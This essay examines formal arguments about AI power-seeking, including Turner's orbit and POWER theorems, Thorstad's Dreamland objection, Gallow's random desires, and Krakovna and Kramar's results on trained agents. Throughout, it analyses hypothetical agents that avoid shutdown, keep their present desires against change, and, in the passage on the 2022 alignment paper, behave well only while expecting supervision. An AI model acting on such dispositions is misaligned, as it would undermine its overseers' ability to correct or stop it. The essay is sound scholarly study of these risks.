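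The condition can fail even in an environment that looks symmetrical. Suppose the agent starts at the origin of a grid and the only features are its coordinates, *x* and *y*. If it goes left, it reaches (−1, 0) and can continue to (−1, −1). If it goes right, it reaches (1, 0) and can continue to (1, 1). The state diagram is the same on both sides, and if every square had its own reward, the goals would split evenly. But swapping the labels *x* and *y* never turns a negative coordinate into a positive one. If both weights are −1, the agent goes left, and swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so left is optimal for that whole orbit. If both are +1, right is optimal for the whole orbit, so neither action has an orbit majority.

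A different relabelling, reversing the signs of both weights, turns every preference for left into a preference for right. A prior that treats positive and negative weights alike would therefore still make each direction equally likely to be best. Whether that prior is sensible depends on what the coordinates stand for. For example, a designer who wants a robot to move towards a charger at (1, 1) has no reason to consider both signs equally plausible.

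Turner generalises the requirement to any set of plausible goals. If a plausible reward function favours the smaller branch, the swapped reward function must be plausible too. The pairing argument then works within that set, and the "random noise" that fills most orbits no longer matters. He thinks designers can express a wide enough range of goals for the requirement to hold where it should, but the coordinates example shows that one has to check.

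Sometimes the symmetry is unnecessary because we can look at the plausible weights directly. Turner considers the strategy game StarCraft II with a reward for the resources the agent holds at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, he expects training to produce a policy that gathers it and avoids losing. If all the weights are negative, he expects a policy that throws its resources away and does not try to avoid losing. A commenter pointed out that an agent starting with large stocks might have to fight its opponent before it could get rid of them, and Turner agreed that his answer was specific to the standard game. He does not need to permute weights, because he considers what each kind of goal that a designer might choose would lead to.

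The same reasoning applies to the robot's log. If the reward can depend only on whether the robot is off and which room it is in, there are five features to permute. With or without the log, four fifths of the arrangements of five different weights then favour staying on.

### Goals about whole histories

A reward function over states can't express a goal such as "flip each light twice, in order" unless the states record the order. A more general approach assigns a single number, a utility, to the agent's whole history. In 2021 Turner extended his results to these utilities, comparing those that depend only on what the agent has observed with those that also depend on what it has done.

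His example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect what it sees. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, dying leads to one possible sequence of observations. Flipping the second pixel instead leaves 49 free choices among 10,000 pixels, which gives 10¹⁹⁶ sequences. So for any utility function over observations, the permuted versions that strictly favour flipping the second pixel outnumber those that strictly favour dying by at least 10¹⁹⁶ to 1.

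If the utility can also depend on the actions, the majority disappears. A dead agent still picks a pixel at each step, though this has no effect, so there are 10¹⁹⁶ histories on each side. A swap pairs each history on one side with one on the other, so the goals split exactly evenly, as in the smaller action log example.

Turner also compares these counts with a count of states, using an image of only 2 by 2 pixels. Suppose the agent stays forever in its last state and only average reward counts. He gives one final state after dying and 16 after surviving, one for each possible image, but the agent can reach only 8 of those images. It has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, so the number of flips by the end is fixed, and the number of pixels that differ between the first and final images must be even or odd to match. Only half of the 16 images meet that condition.

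| What the goal can depend on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Guaranteed odds for surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 8 | 8 to 1 |
| All observations | 1 | about 3 × 10²⁹ | about 3 × 10²⁹ to 1 |
| All observations and actions | about 3 × 10²⁹ | about 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 1 |

The correction halves the odds in the first row but does not change Turner's general conclusion. He describes instrumental convergence as moderate for goals about states, strong for goals about observations, and absent for unrestricted goals about observations and actions. These claims apply to deterministic environments. He writes that the result depends on the details when chance affects what the agent observes.

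A finer description of states can increase or remove the difference between the number of futures after survival and the number after death. Recording observations adds distinctions only among the futures of an agent that survives, because a dead agent has only one possible sequence of observations. Recording actions as well adds enough distinctions after death to make the two numbers equal.

This does not mean that letting an agent's goal refer to its own actions would remove the danger, a possibility that a reader raised with Turner. The goals that can refer to actions and observations include all those that ignore the actions, and an agent with one of these will behave just as it would have before. The even split describes the whole set of goals and is no guide to the few that a designer would write down. Turner expected practical goals to be much more structured than a random preference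 over histories, so he expected instrumental convergence to show up in practice.

### Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the shutdown argument on the grounds that it depends on how states are described. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he takes the environment with two rooms and replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

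If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Three states are enough, provided the agent can also stay in each of them. The first corresponds to the state through which the agent enters the room, and the other two correspond to the states between which it can then move. Both reachability conditions of proposition 6.9 then hold, so entering Dreamland tends to be optimal compared with entering either room at every discount rate.

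This result is stronger than the one for avoiding shutdown. Thorstad also states the shutdown result for every discount rate, but it holds only for average reward, because the agent takes time to settle into a room. Dreamland has no such delay, because the agent can stay in the first state it enters.

If Dreamland is large, it is best in most arrangements of the reward. Suppose it has 100 of the environment's 107 states, and one state has reward 1 while the others have 0. By average reward, Dreamland is best in 100 of the 107 arrangements, one of the rooms is best in 4, and the other 3 are ties.

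Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, designers can easily remove the threat they describe by providing a Dreamland and teaching their systems about it. If they reply instead that a sophisticated agent would see that all of Dreamland's states are much alike and value them alike, then the number of states no longer matters. Shutdown's being a single state in the diagram then can't show that most agents avoid it, because replacing that state with a network of a hundred might not change behaviour much. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but thinks it abandons the style of argument that produced the conclusion about shutdown.

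Someone can accept the first horn without endorsing Dreamland as a safety measure. The majority is taken over all the ways of assigning rewards to the 107 states, and in most of them the highest reward falls on one of the Dreamland states, each a particular way of counting sheep. Adding Dreamland to an existing system's world doesn't reshuffle that system's rewards. If the system gets reward only for winning at chess, all 100 new states give it none, so it has no reason to enter Dreamland.

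The second horn weakens the argument less than Thorstad suggests. Instead of counting the states in a diagram, one can count the distinctions that rewards can make. If the reward can't distinguish between the states of Dreamland, they share one weight, and for average reward the whole network counts as a single one-state loop. This restores the old result that most arrangements favour avoiding Dreamland. If the reward distinguishes between ten kinds of dream, the network counts as ten such loops. With a single reward of 1 to place, ten placements then favour Dreamland and four favour avoiding it. With three kinds of dream or fewer, most placements would favour avoiding it. On this view, Thorstad's second horn is a special case of rewards over features, and the theorems still apply once someone specifies the features.

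But accepting that "once" means accepting an important part of his objection. The shutdown argument began by treating shutdown as one state and survival as many. To defend that choice, one has to argue that the goals people give a machine distinguish between more of the futures it can bring about while active than of those it can bring about after shutdown. This seems reasonable for ordinary shutdown, since a machine that is off can't choose between futures, unlike a machine in Dreamland, which is still running and choosing. But this is an argument about machines and their goals, and one has to make it before the theorem can contribute anything.

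### What to settle before counting

The vase dispute also depended partly on how someone drew the room. In each of these cases, it helps to ask which differences between states the reward can depend on. If nobody can name a goal that a designer might actually choose and that values two listed states differently, those states should share a reward in every arrangement. Where the reward depends on features, one also has to check that swapping the states corresponds to swapping features.

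Extra detail in the description of states makes avoiding shutdown look more common if only a surviving agent can vary it, and less common if an inactive agent can vary it too, so a check should also cover which kind of detail the description includes. If adding a log changes the ratio from 4:1 to 1:1, the ratio mostly reflects how the log was described.

Who decides which states count as different depends on whether the argument is about an existing system. If it is, the system's encodings limit which states the reward can distinguish, and the people who write the reward choose which of those distinctions to use. An outsider can look up both. If nobody has built the system yet, the modeller has to guess, and should fix the list of states before finding out which action it favours.

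## When there is no symmetry: calculating with a probability distribution over rewards

Someone who has settled the list of states and found no symmetry can still choose a reward prior and calculate the probability that each action is optimal. This gives a definite number in any finite environment, including those with random destinations or unequal cycles. But the number holds only for the chosen prior, and a different prior can make a different action more likely to be optimal.

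### Calculating an optimality probability

Turner and colleagues define an action's optimality probability as the probability that the action is optimal for a reward function drawn from the prior. If two actions tie for best, both count as optimal.

In the candy example, the extra step in the waiting state removes the symmetry when the discount rate γ is below 1, but the example is simple enough to calculate by hand. Let C be the reward for candy, W the reward of the waiting state, and M the larger of the rewards for chocolate and the hug. On POWER's scale, taking the candy is worth C and waiting is worth (1 − γ)W + γM.

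Now suppose all the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that C is higher than some number *t* in that range is 1 − *t*, so only the average value of waiting matters. W is 1/2 on average and M is 2/3, so candy is best with probability

1 − (1 − γ)/2 − 2γ/3 = (3 − γ)/6

That equals 0.42 at γ = 0.5 and 0.35 at γ = 0.9. Under this prior, waiting is favored at every discount rate above 0, which the symmetry check could not establish.

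For most environments, the calculation requires a computer. Turner and colleagues link to a program that calculates POWER and optimality probabilities for small deterministic environments under the uniform prior. In a somewhat larger environment, one can pick reward functions at random, find an optimal policy for each, and count how often each action is optimal. Ten thousand reward functions give the probability to within about one percentage point, but this requires solving the environment ten thousand times. In an early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues concede that calculating POWER exactly is infeasible for any nontrivial environment.

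### Why Turner moved from IID priors to orbits

The paper's 2019 and 2020 versions relied on IID priors throughout. One early theorem concerns an agent whose non-dominated futures all end in one-state loops. Each loop is equally likely to have the highest reward, so in the limit as γ approaches 1, the probability that ending in a given group of loops is optimal equals the group's share of all the loops. If the group contains two of the five loops, the probability is 2/5.

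Another early theorem connected POWER with optimal behaviour. If one set of futures contributed 100 times as much to a state's POWER as another, then under the uniform prior it was at least 50 times as likely to contain the best future. Using the theorem to estimate this probability required already knowing it, because a set's contribution was calculated by weighting its futures by their probability of being optimal. Turner later called the relationship a bit tautological, though it had seemed to show that agents generally move towards power.

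A later draft, still limited to IID priors, proved that the transitions alone don't always determine which action is more likely to be optimal. In its example, going up and going right are equally likely to be optimal under the uniform prior. If the prior instead gives higher rewards more weight, so that a reward falls below *x* with probability *x*², going up is more likely to be optimal, with a probability of about 0.54 at γ = 0.5.

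The larger problem was that nobody chooses reward functions by drawing a separate random number for each state. According to the 2019 version, little of interest could be proved without identical distributions, because a prior can be tailored to make any part of an environment attractive. Turner has said that he searched on and off for half a year for a way to cover other priors. He then noticed that the relabelling he had used in the IID proofs also turns each reward function that favours the smaller branch into one that favours the larger branch, and that this pairing doesn't depend on any prior.

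### What an orbit majority implies about IID priors

The newer results include the older kind. Permuting the states leaves an IID prior unchanged, because every state's reward has the same distribution, so the prior's orbit has only one member, the prior itself. An action with an orbit majority over another is therefore at least as likely to be optimal under every IID prior, which is lemma B.3 of Turner and colleagues. The same reasoning covers any other prior that permuting the states leaves unchanged, even if the rewards are not independent.

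The lemma can also quickly refute a claimed majority. If the action is strictly less likely than the other to be optimal under even one IID prior, it has no orbit majority. So if one IID prior makes the first action strictly more likely to be optimal and another makes the second strictly more likely, neither action has a majority over the other.

The converse is false, because a majority in most orbits can outweigh the opposite majority in the rest. The next example has orbits of both kinds.

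### One final state against two lotteries

The random-ghost example shows how much can depend on the prior. In this example, only average reward counts. Going left leads to one final state, and going right leads to a choice between two 50/50 lotteries, "up" and "down", over four other final states.

Under the uniform prior, suppose the final state on the left has reward *x*. The probability that an average of two uniform rewards is below *x* is 2*x*² if *x* is at most 1/2, and 1 − 2(1 − *x*)² if it is higher. Going left is best only if both lotteries have an average below *x*, and the lotteries are independent, so we square that probability and average the result over all values of *x*:

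- The values of *x* up to 1/2 contribute 1/40.
- The values above 1/2 contribute 1/3 + 1/40.

The total is 23/60, which leaves the 37/60 given earlier for going right.

Now take a single orbit instead. The environment has seven states, counting the start and the junction. Give them the rewards −1, −10, −100, −1,000, −10,000, −100,000 and −1,000,000 in some order. The worse of two such rewards mostly determines their average. For example, −1 and −1,000 average −500.5, which is much worse than −100. So a lottery is better than going left only if both of its final states have better rewards than the one on the left.

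The answer then depends on how the left state's reward ranks among the five final states:

- **Best or second best.** At most one of the other four rewards is better, so neither lottery has two better ones, and left is always best.
- **Third best.** Two of the other rewards are better. They fall in the same lottery in a third of the arrangements, and then right is best. In the other two thirds left is best.
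- **Fourth or fifth.** At least one lottery has two better rewards, so right is always best.

Each rank is equally likely, so left is best in 1/5 + 1/5 + 2/15 = 8/15 of the arrangements, or 2,688 of 5,040. The rewards are all different, so ties do not cause this reversal.

Even a sensible prior, such as an IID one, can often produce rewards in an orbit like this. The table compares five IID priors for the same environment.

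| Prior for each state's reward | Left is best | Right is best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to the power *k*, with *k* any whole number from 1 to 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Exponential: mostly small gains, a few large ones | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Uniform | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Exponential with the sign reversed: mostly small losses, a few large ones | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Minus 10 to the power *k*, with the same *k* | 0.53 | 0.47 |

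If the extreme rewards are jackpots, going right is a good choice, because four of the five final states are there and half of a jackpot is still a lot. If they are disasters, each lottery has two chances of including one, and half of a disaster is still very bad. The top and bottom priors are far-fetched, but even between the more plausible exponential priors, the probability for going right varies from 0.58 to 0.69.

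This can also happen when the transitions are deterministic. At γ = 0.5, the candy example gives equal weight to the waiting state and to everything after it, so the value of waiting is an average of two rewards. With the rewards −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000, candy is best in 70 of the 120 arrangements, even though waiting is best with probability 0.58 under the uniform prior.

Without a symmetry, anyone who reports an optimality probability should state the prior they used and try a few others, including some with rare large gains and rare large losses. If the results all agree, that is evidence of a robust tendency, but not proof.

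### More POWER on average, but less often optimal

Calculating POWER also requires a prior, but POWER is not a reliable guide to the probability that an action is optimal. For example, the lounge has more POWER than the hall, 3/4 against 2/3, but is the better first move only a third of the time. Turner and colleagues use the same layout in an appendix titled "Seeking POWER can be a detour".

POWER is a mean, so reward functions count for more when more depends on the choice, whereas an optimality probability counts every reward function equally, however much better the better action is. In this environment, the lounge has the highest of the three rewards for a third of the reward functions. For those, access to the lounge adds 1/4 on average, the expected gap between the highest and second-highest of three uniform rewards. For the other two thirds, it adds nothing in the long run. The overall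 average is therefore 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3.

The hall is better more often because of those other two thirds, for which it only saves a step. At γ = 0.99, saving a step is worth at most 0.01 on POWER's scale. When the lounge is better, its advantage is large.

The appropriate measure depends on when the agent learns its goal. An early version of the paper describes an agent that periodically receives a new task and can move around between tasks. Before it knows the next task, it should wait in a state from which it can do well on average, and POWER roughly measures how well it can do on average from a given state. An agent that already has its goal should go straight towards it. Outsiders trying to predict this agent may not know its goal, but the agent does, so it has no reason to keep options open for other goals.

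By lemma B.3, the calculation under the uniform prior also shows that an action can tend to seek more POWER without tending to be optimal. Going to the lounge tends to seek more POWER in the orbit of every bounded prior, because the agent can reach everything from the lounge that it can reach from the hall. But it does not tend to be optimal, because it is less likely to be optimal under an IID prior.

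An earlier draft has a more lopsided case, with a discount rate of 0.12 and the prior that gives higher rewards more weight. The first action leads to a later choice and the second doesn't, so the first gives more POWER, but the second is optimal with probability of about 0.91. Having a choice would presumably count as more power than having none under any reasonable definition, so a different formula for POWER wouldn't remove the mismatch.

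### Priors that favour simple goals

A simplicity prior gives extra weight to orderly reward functions, such as one that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, whereas an IID prior does not. It bases each reward function's probability on the programs that compute it on some fixed general-purpose computer, and each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. Someone might hope that the reward functions that favour power-seeking need such long programs that they get little probability under this prior.

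In 2021 Turner proved that this hope fails wherever the conditions of proposition 6.9 or theorem 6.13 hold. Here "power-seeking" means favouring the larger branch. There is a constant *c* such that

probability of power-seeking reward functions ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × probability of those that favour the smaller branch

To see why, take any program for a reward function that favours the smaller branch, and add instructions that swap the states before looking up their rewards. The longer program computes a reward function that favours the larger branch. The added instructions can be short because they can find a suitable swap by trying every permutation, and they add the same *c* bits to every program. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so the functions that favour the larger branch have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the total probability of those that favour the smaller one.

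This is a weak guarantee. If the swap takes 10 bits, the power-seeking reward functions get at least 1/1,024 of the probability of the others. At 100 bits, the guaranteed fraction is less than one part in 10³⁰. Turner calls the bound loose, with good reason, because it counts only the power-seeking reward functions that come from one swap. It leaves out those that come from other swaps and those that can be written down directly. He expects the true share to be much larger, but he can't prove that it exceeds one half, because on some computers the programs that favour the smaller branch may be especially short.

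A bound of the same form also follows without any symmetry. In the candy example with average reward, a short program of *k* bits gives chocolate reward 1 and everything else 0, so power-seeking reward functions have a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ. An equally short program does the same for candy, so reward functions that favour candy have a similar lower bound. The theorem therefore shows that some simple goals are power-seeking, which a single example would also show. Which kind of reward function is more probable depends on the computer and the environment. The orbit results don't settle this either, because a simplicity prior can treat states differently and may be one of the exceptions in its orbit.

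### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, applies a prior to Bostrom's thesis directly, without Markov decision processes. His agent is Sia, the superintelligence about whose desires we know nothing. He represents those desires by a number for each way the world could turn out, with a higher number if her desires are better satisfied. He calls the desires randomly sampled if our uncertainty about them meets three conditions:

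- We expect every world to satisfy her desires equally well.
- The number for each world is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.
- Learning the numbers for some worlds tells us nothing about the numbers for others.

An IID prior with a symmetric distribution, such as the uniform one, meets all three conditions.

Gallow also assumes that a world includes what Sia chose, so two different acts can never lead to the same world. He defends this with the example of an agent that wants to calculate digits of π. The agent may dislike taking time away from its calculations to seize resources, and a model shouldn't exclude that preference in advance.

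Gallow proves from the three conditions that if two acts differ in their expected consequences, randomly sampled desires are equally likely to favour either one, however much power or money one of them would bring. But with three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best, and Gallow finds three biases.

For his result about leaving less to chance, Gallow also assumes that the numbers assigned to possible worlds follow normal distributions with the same mean and spread. An act that could lead to many possible worlds has an expected value close to the mean, because high and low numbers cancel out. An act with a certain result is more often very good or very bad, and an act needs to be very good to beat several rivals. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain result and about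 0.71 for a 50/50 lottery. In his example with three acts, the chances of being best are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

**Keeping more choices.** Suppose Sia can take the one prize available today or wait and choose from four others tomorrow, and the game ends when she takes one. If her desires for the five prizes are identically distributed, today's prize is the best with probability 1/5, so she waits with probability 4/5. Gallow considers both an agent that commits to a whole plan at the start and one that predicts what its later self will choose, and finds a bias toward keeping more choices in both. This distinction doesn't arise for the agents in the earlier sections, because an optimal policy for a fixed reward function remains optimal at every later state.

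**Preserving desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two worlds by her present standards, while changing them leaves her with only one. So she is more likely to keep them. If the values she now assigns to the three worlds have the same distribution, the probability that she keeps her desires is 2/3.

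The biases towards certainty and towards choice can conflict. In a discussion of the draft, Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision. In the lottery example, where they do conflict, normally distributed rewards make going left best with probability 0.37 and each lottery best with probability 0.32. The certain outcome is more likely to be best than either lottery, but going right is still more likely to be best than going left, with probability 0.63.

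Under Gallow's conditions, going right is always at least as likely to be best as going left, because left beats "up" with probability 1/2 and so can't beat both "up" and "down" more often than that. Only a lopsided prior, such as the one with rare disasters, can make left more likely to be best. But if there are two certain outcomes on the left and three lotteries on the right, each spread over a huge number of final states, the bias towards certainty makes going left more likely to be best. All three lotteries are worth about the average, so going right is best only if both certain outcomes are below average, which happens about a quarter of the time.

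Gallow finds these biases modest for several reasons. A bias can make an act more likely than its alternatives and still leave it unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, yet hardly anyone will pick 500,000,000. The biases also don't correspond well to Bostrom's list. Sia may leave more to chance by enhancing her own intelligence, since she can't know what she will choose afterwards. A future without humans may also contain fewer choices for her, because agents force decisions on one another. Gallow accepts that Sia might resist a shutdown meant to change her desires, but notes that humans may also help her satisfy them. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

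In one of Gallow's examples, the option that leaves Sia more choices is also the one that could kill her. She can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same decision again. Gallow argues that she is much more likely to play, because only one plan starts with the safe option and many start with roulette.

This result depends on what counts as a separate outcome. Suppose the states record only whether Sia is still deciding, safe or dead. If she always plays, she eventually dies. Judged by average reward, her choice is then between being safe and being dead, and half the goals favor each. The extra plans matter in Gallow's model because worlds also differ in how many rounds she played, so random desires can differ over more outcomes, as with the robot's log.

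The independence condition deserves the most scrutiny, because an agent that values a world with a thousand paperclips will probably also value one with a thousand and one. When the values of similar worlds are correlated, having more of them to choose from is worth less. If the four later prizes always had the same value, Sia would wait with probability 1/2 instead of 4/5. Gallow acknowledged that his probability distribution over desires is the natural place to object, but asked what distribution an objector would use instead. That is a fair question, and anyone who says that "most" goals favour something in an asymmetric environment has to answer it.

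### The two methods compared

The two methods make different assumptions, and using both is often worthwhile. A symmetry argument gives a result that holds for every list of rewards. A calculation gives the size of the tendency under a particular prior, and can also give an answer where there is no symmetry.

| | Finding a symmetry | Calculating with a reward prior |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes about the environment | An exact copy of the smaller branch in the larger one, and no interference from other options | Known transitions, and few enough states to find optimal policies |
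| What it assumes about goals | Every arrangement of the same rewards counts equally | A probability for every set of reward functions |
| What it proves | An orbit majority, and so the same verdict under every IID prior | The exact probability that each action is optimal under one prior, or an estimate from random samples |
| Size of the tendency | A lower bound, such as *n* to one for *n* separate copies | A definite number |
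| Effect of a slight change in the transitions | The proof can fail completely | The probability usually changes only slightly if the prior is continuous |
| What it leaves open | What happens without a copy, and whether real goals resemble random arrangements | Whether other priors agree, and whether the chosen prior resembles the goals of any real system |

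## What a majority of reward functions says about a trained system

Neither method shows whether the goals it counts resemble those of any real system. An orbit majority describes agents that always find an optimal policy. It counts every arrangement of the rewards, including many that no training process would produce. It also concerns keeping options open, which an agent can do without harming anyone. A warning about trained systems has to address all three gaps. Turner and colleagues leave the gap between optimal and learned policies to future work.

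### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Turner and Tadepalli did part of that work a year later. They replace the optimal agent with any decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses among outcomes with certain probabilities. Call the smaller set of outcomes A and the larger one B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes it more likely to choose from A than from B into one that makes it more likely to choose from B than from A.

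The orbit majority then follows by the same pairing argument as before, without assuming optimality. The permutation doesn't have to be an involution, because the definition now requires the preference to reverse, which the earlier proof used the involution to show. Odds of *n* to one require *n* permutations that redirect the choice and keep the parameter within the allowed set, and no two of them may ever produce the same setting.

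The parameter need not be a goal. In one example, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the outcome from death to survival, so five times as many numbers lead to survival as to death. A procedure that picks death for every number is not retargetable.

The most general result covers every procedure that depends only on the expected utility of the available options. The larger set must contain *n* copies of the smaller one, and swapping the smaller set with any of these copies must leave the full set of options unchanged, which rules out interference from a third option. The odds then favour the larger set by at least *n* to one, whether the agent maximises utility, minimises it, or even picks the option whose utility is closest to some arbitrary number.

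A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that reach some threshold. Satisficers are retargetable too, although they look like a safer design because an agent that needs only a hundred paperclips has less reason to go to extremes. The table counts the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 in the candy example, for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Waiting is more likely | Tie | Candy is more likely |
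|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli work through the case of a satisficer with a threshold of 3. If candy is assigned 0, the satisficer never takes it. If candy is assigned 10 or 5, one other outcome also meets the threshold, and the satisficer takes each with probability 1/2. According to their caption, two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour the larger set, but by the numbers above it, only one third do and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds because no arrangement favours candy.

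With a threshold of 0, every outcome is acceptable and the satisficer waits with probability 2/3, whatever the rewards. So an undemanding agent can have a stronger tendency to wait than an optimal one, because it picks an outcome at random and waiting leads to more of the outcomes. This assumes that it can reach any outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare such an agent to someone who drives to a randomly chosen destination, rather than someone who turns the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moves at random is like the second driver, and will soon run into a ghost.

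The result doesn't apply to systems that imitate people, because they don't choose by expected utility. Turner has suggested that their bias towards ordinary human behaviour makes catastrophic behaviour less likely.

Learning algorithms also run for a limited time. Turner and Tadepalli expect that, under "rather mild conditions", a procedure whose choices gradually approach those of a procedure with an orbit majority will also have that majority after some finite time. The conditions may be stricter than this suggests, since even a tiny error can break a tie, as in the orbit of 10, 10 and 0.

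### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps in a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

They start with the player's first move, which can be to climb down a ladder or take one of four other actions. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the best one, the orbit majority against climbing down is four to one. They prove the same for a simple learner that tries out actions, estimates their rewards and then picks the best.

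This majority comes from counting actions and has little to do with their consequences. Suppose every action except climbing down killed the player. If each action had its own reward, the count would still favour a deadly action by four to one. If the rewards belonged to later outcomes, most arrangements would favour climbing down and surviving. As with the robot's log, the answer depends on what the reward function can distinguish.

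Next, they let the agent act for 1,000 steps and reward only the final screen. Far more screens require leaving the first room than staying in it, because the score, the inventory and the room can all vary. If the screens that require leaving outnumber the others by *n* to one, rounded down, then the arrangements that favour leaving also outnumber the others by *n* to one. They prove this for an agent that always finds the screen with the highest reward.

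For algorithms that people use, the argument is informal. The reward is now a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end, so the designer chooses four weights. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of weights can lead it out, and it is not retargetable.

Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, which contain a sword, and every item has a different positive weight. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their weights will make the agent leave. But their list of possible inventories includes one with both items, which is always worth more than the key alone. An agent that reliably gets the best inventory would therefore leave under any positive weights, and the swap argument is needed only for agents that don't.

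They think Go-Explore, an algorithm that has solved the game, is probably more retargetable still, and they speculate that better algorithms generally are. If the reward changes from staying at the start to finishing the game, a strong algorithm will learn to finish it and a weak one won't. On this view, the tendency to seek power grows with capability. In 2022 they wrote that agents at the time weren't dangerous because they couldn't learn such complex behaviour.

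This is partly right, since an algorithm that responds to only one reward function is not very useful. But a useful algorithm only has to respond to the tasks people set. The theorem also requires it to respond to permuted reward functions, most of which describe nothing anyone wants done.

Turner has given an example where this fails. An agent has a trillion possible actions, of which two lead to chocolate and the rest divide evenly between candy and a hug. A learner that tries a hundred of them will almost certainly never find the chocolate, so giving chocolate the highest reward won't lead the learner to choose it. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Candy is usually chosen in two of the six, but this learner chooses it in three.

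He has also proposed training agents in simulation on a variety of reward functions to see whether changing the reward redirects them. In Minecraft, for example, one could reward an agent for ending up in a particular area within a million blocks of the start. He expects weak learners to wander near the start and stronger ones to begin by taming a horse, since most of the areas are far away. Turner and Tadepalli report no such experiment. Their argument about real learning algorithms relies on what is known about how well those algorithms explore.

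### Goals that fit the training data

Even a highly retargetable training process uses the reward its designers chose, so what holds for most reward functions may not matter. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals compatible with training. These are the reward functions for which the agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training.

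Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent was trained on levels that always had a coin at the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both goals compatible with that training. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Training does not determine the rewards of states the agent never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar permute only those rewards. They place the agent in a new state, where one action always leads to a shutdown state and the others lead elsewhere. The agent has never visited the shutdown state, and from the new state it cannot reach any state it visited in training. No reward is negative, and the agent receives the shutdown reward only once.

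Suppose that shutting down is best. Take any other state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and add up its discounted visits, giving full weight to the first step after the choice. If the total is more than 1, this state must have a lower reward than shutdown, because otherwise the agent would do better by going there. Swapping the two rewards gives the higher one to the state that the agent can revisit, so the agent now avoids shutdown. With *n* such states, avoiding shutdown is best for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in each of these restricted orbits, counting ties.

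The number of states that qualify rises with the discount rate. A one-state loop qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

Unlike the shutdown argument of Turner and colleagues, this result holds at discount rates below 1. Their argument fails there because, in their model, an agent that has shut down keeps collecting the reward for that state.

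If the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, whether shutdown is best depends heavily on the sign of the rewards. Suppose the agent can shut down or go straight to any of three one-state loops, at γ = 0.9. A loop's total discounted reward is then ten times its per-step reward. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, staying on is best in all 24 arrangements, because the best loop's total is at least 30 and shutdown gives at most 4. If they are −1, −2, −3 and −4, shutdown is best in all 24, because it gives at least −4 and the best loop's total is at most −10. Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax. An agent penalized for every step would be closer to the second case.

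The argument also needs the unvisited states to be out of reach during training, a condition that is not on their list. Suppose the agent could have taken a path in training that it never tried. A permutation that puts a high reward on that path would make taking it the best choice. The agent's behaviour in training would then no longer be optimal, so the permuted goal would not be compatible. The condition is reasonable for separate levels of a game, but less so for a system that always works in the same world.

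The theorem also doesn't cover a system that has practised shutting down, unless shutdown in the new situation counts as a different state, which again depends on how someone describes the states.

The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a compatible goal at random. The agent in CoinRun ran to the end of the level, which is one of the two goals a person would have guessed. Most compatible reward functions assign unrelated numbers to the unvisited states, and nothing in the CoinRun result suggests that agents learn goals like that.

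There are other reasons to expect training to produce goals that favour power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy with a broad goal that its designers did not intend. Such a policy would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. The good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the goal that motivated it. This argument doesn't need a random draw, but it assumes that the system already has such a goal and understands that people are supervising it.

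*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by Joseph Carlsmith, considers the objection that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways, provided people are actively trying. On this view, humans may seek power because evolution often selected for it and no one was trying to prevent it. Carlsmith still expects the incentives to show up by default in systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives. Both arguments are about what training reinforces, and an orbit count has no bearing on that.

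### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. In the two-room environment, he describes an agent that values shutdown at 3, each of the two inner states of the left room at 2, each of the two inner states of the right room at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down, even though most permutations of its values would make it stay on.

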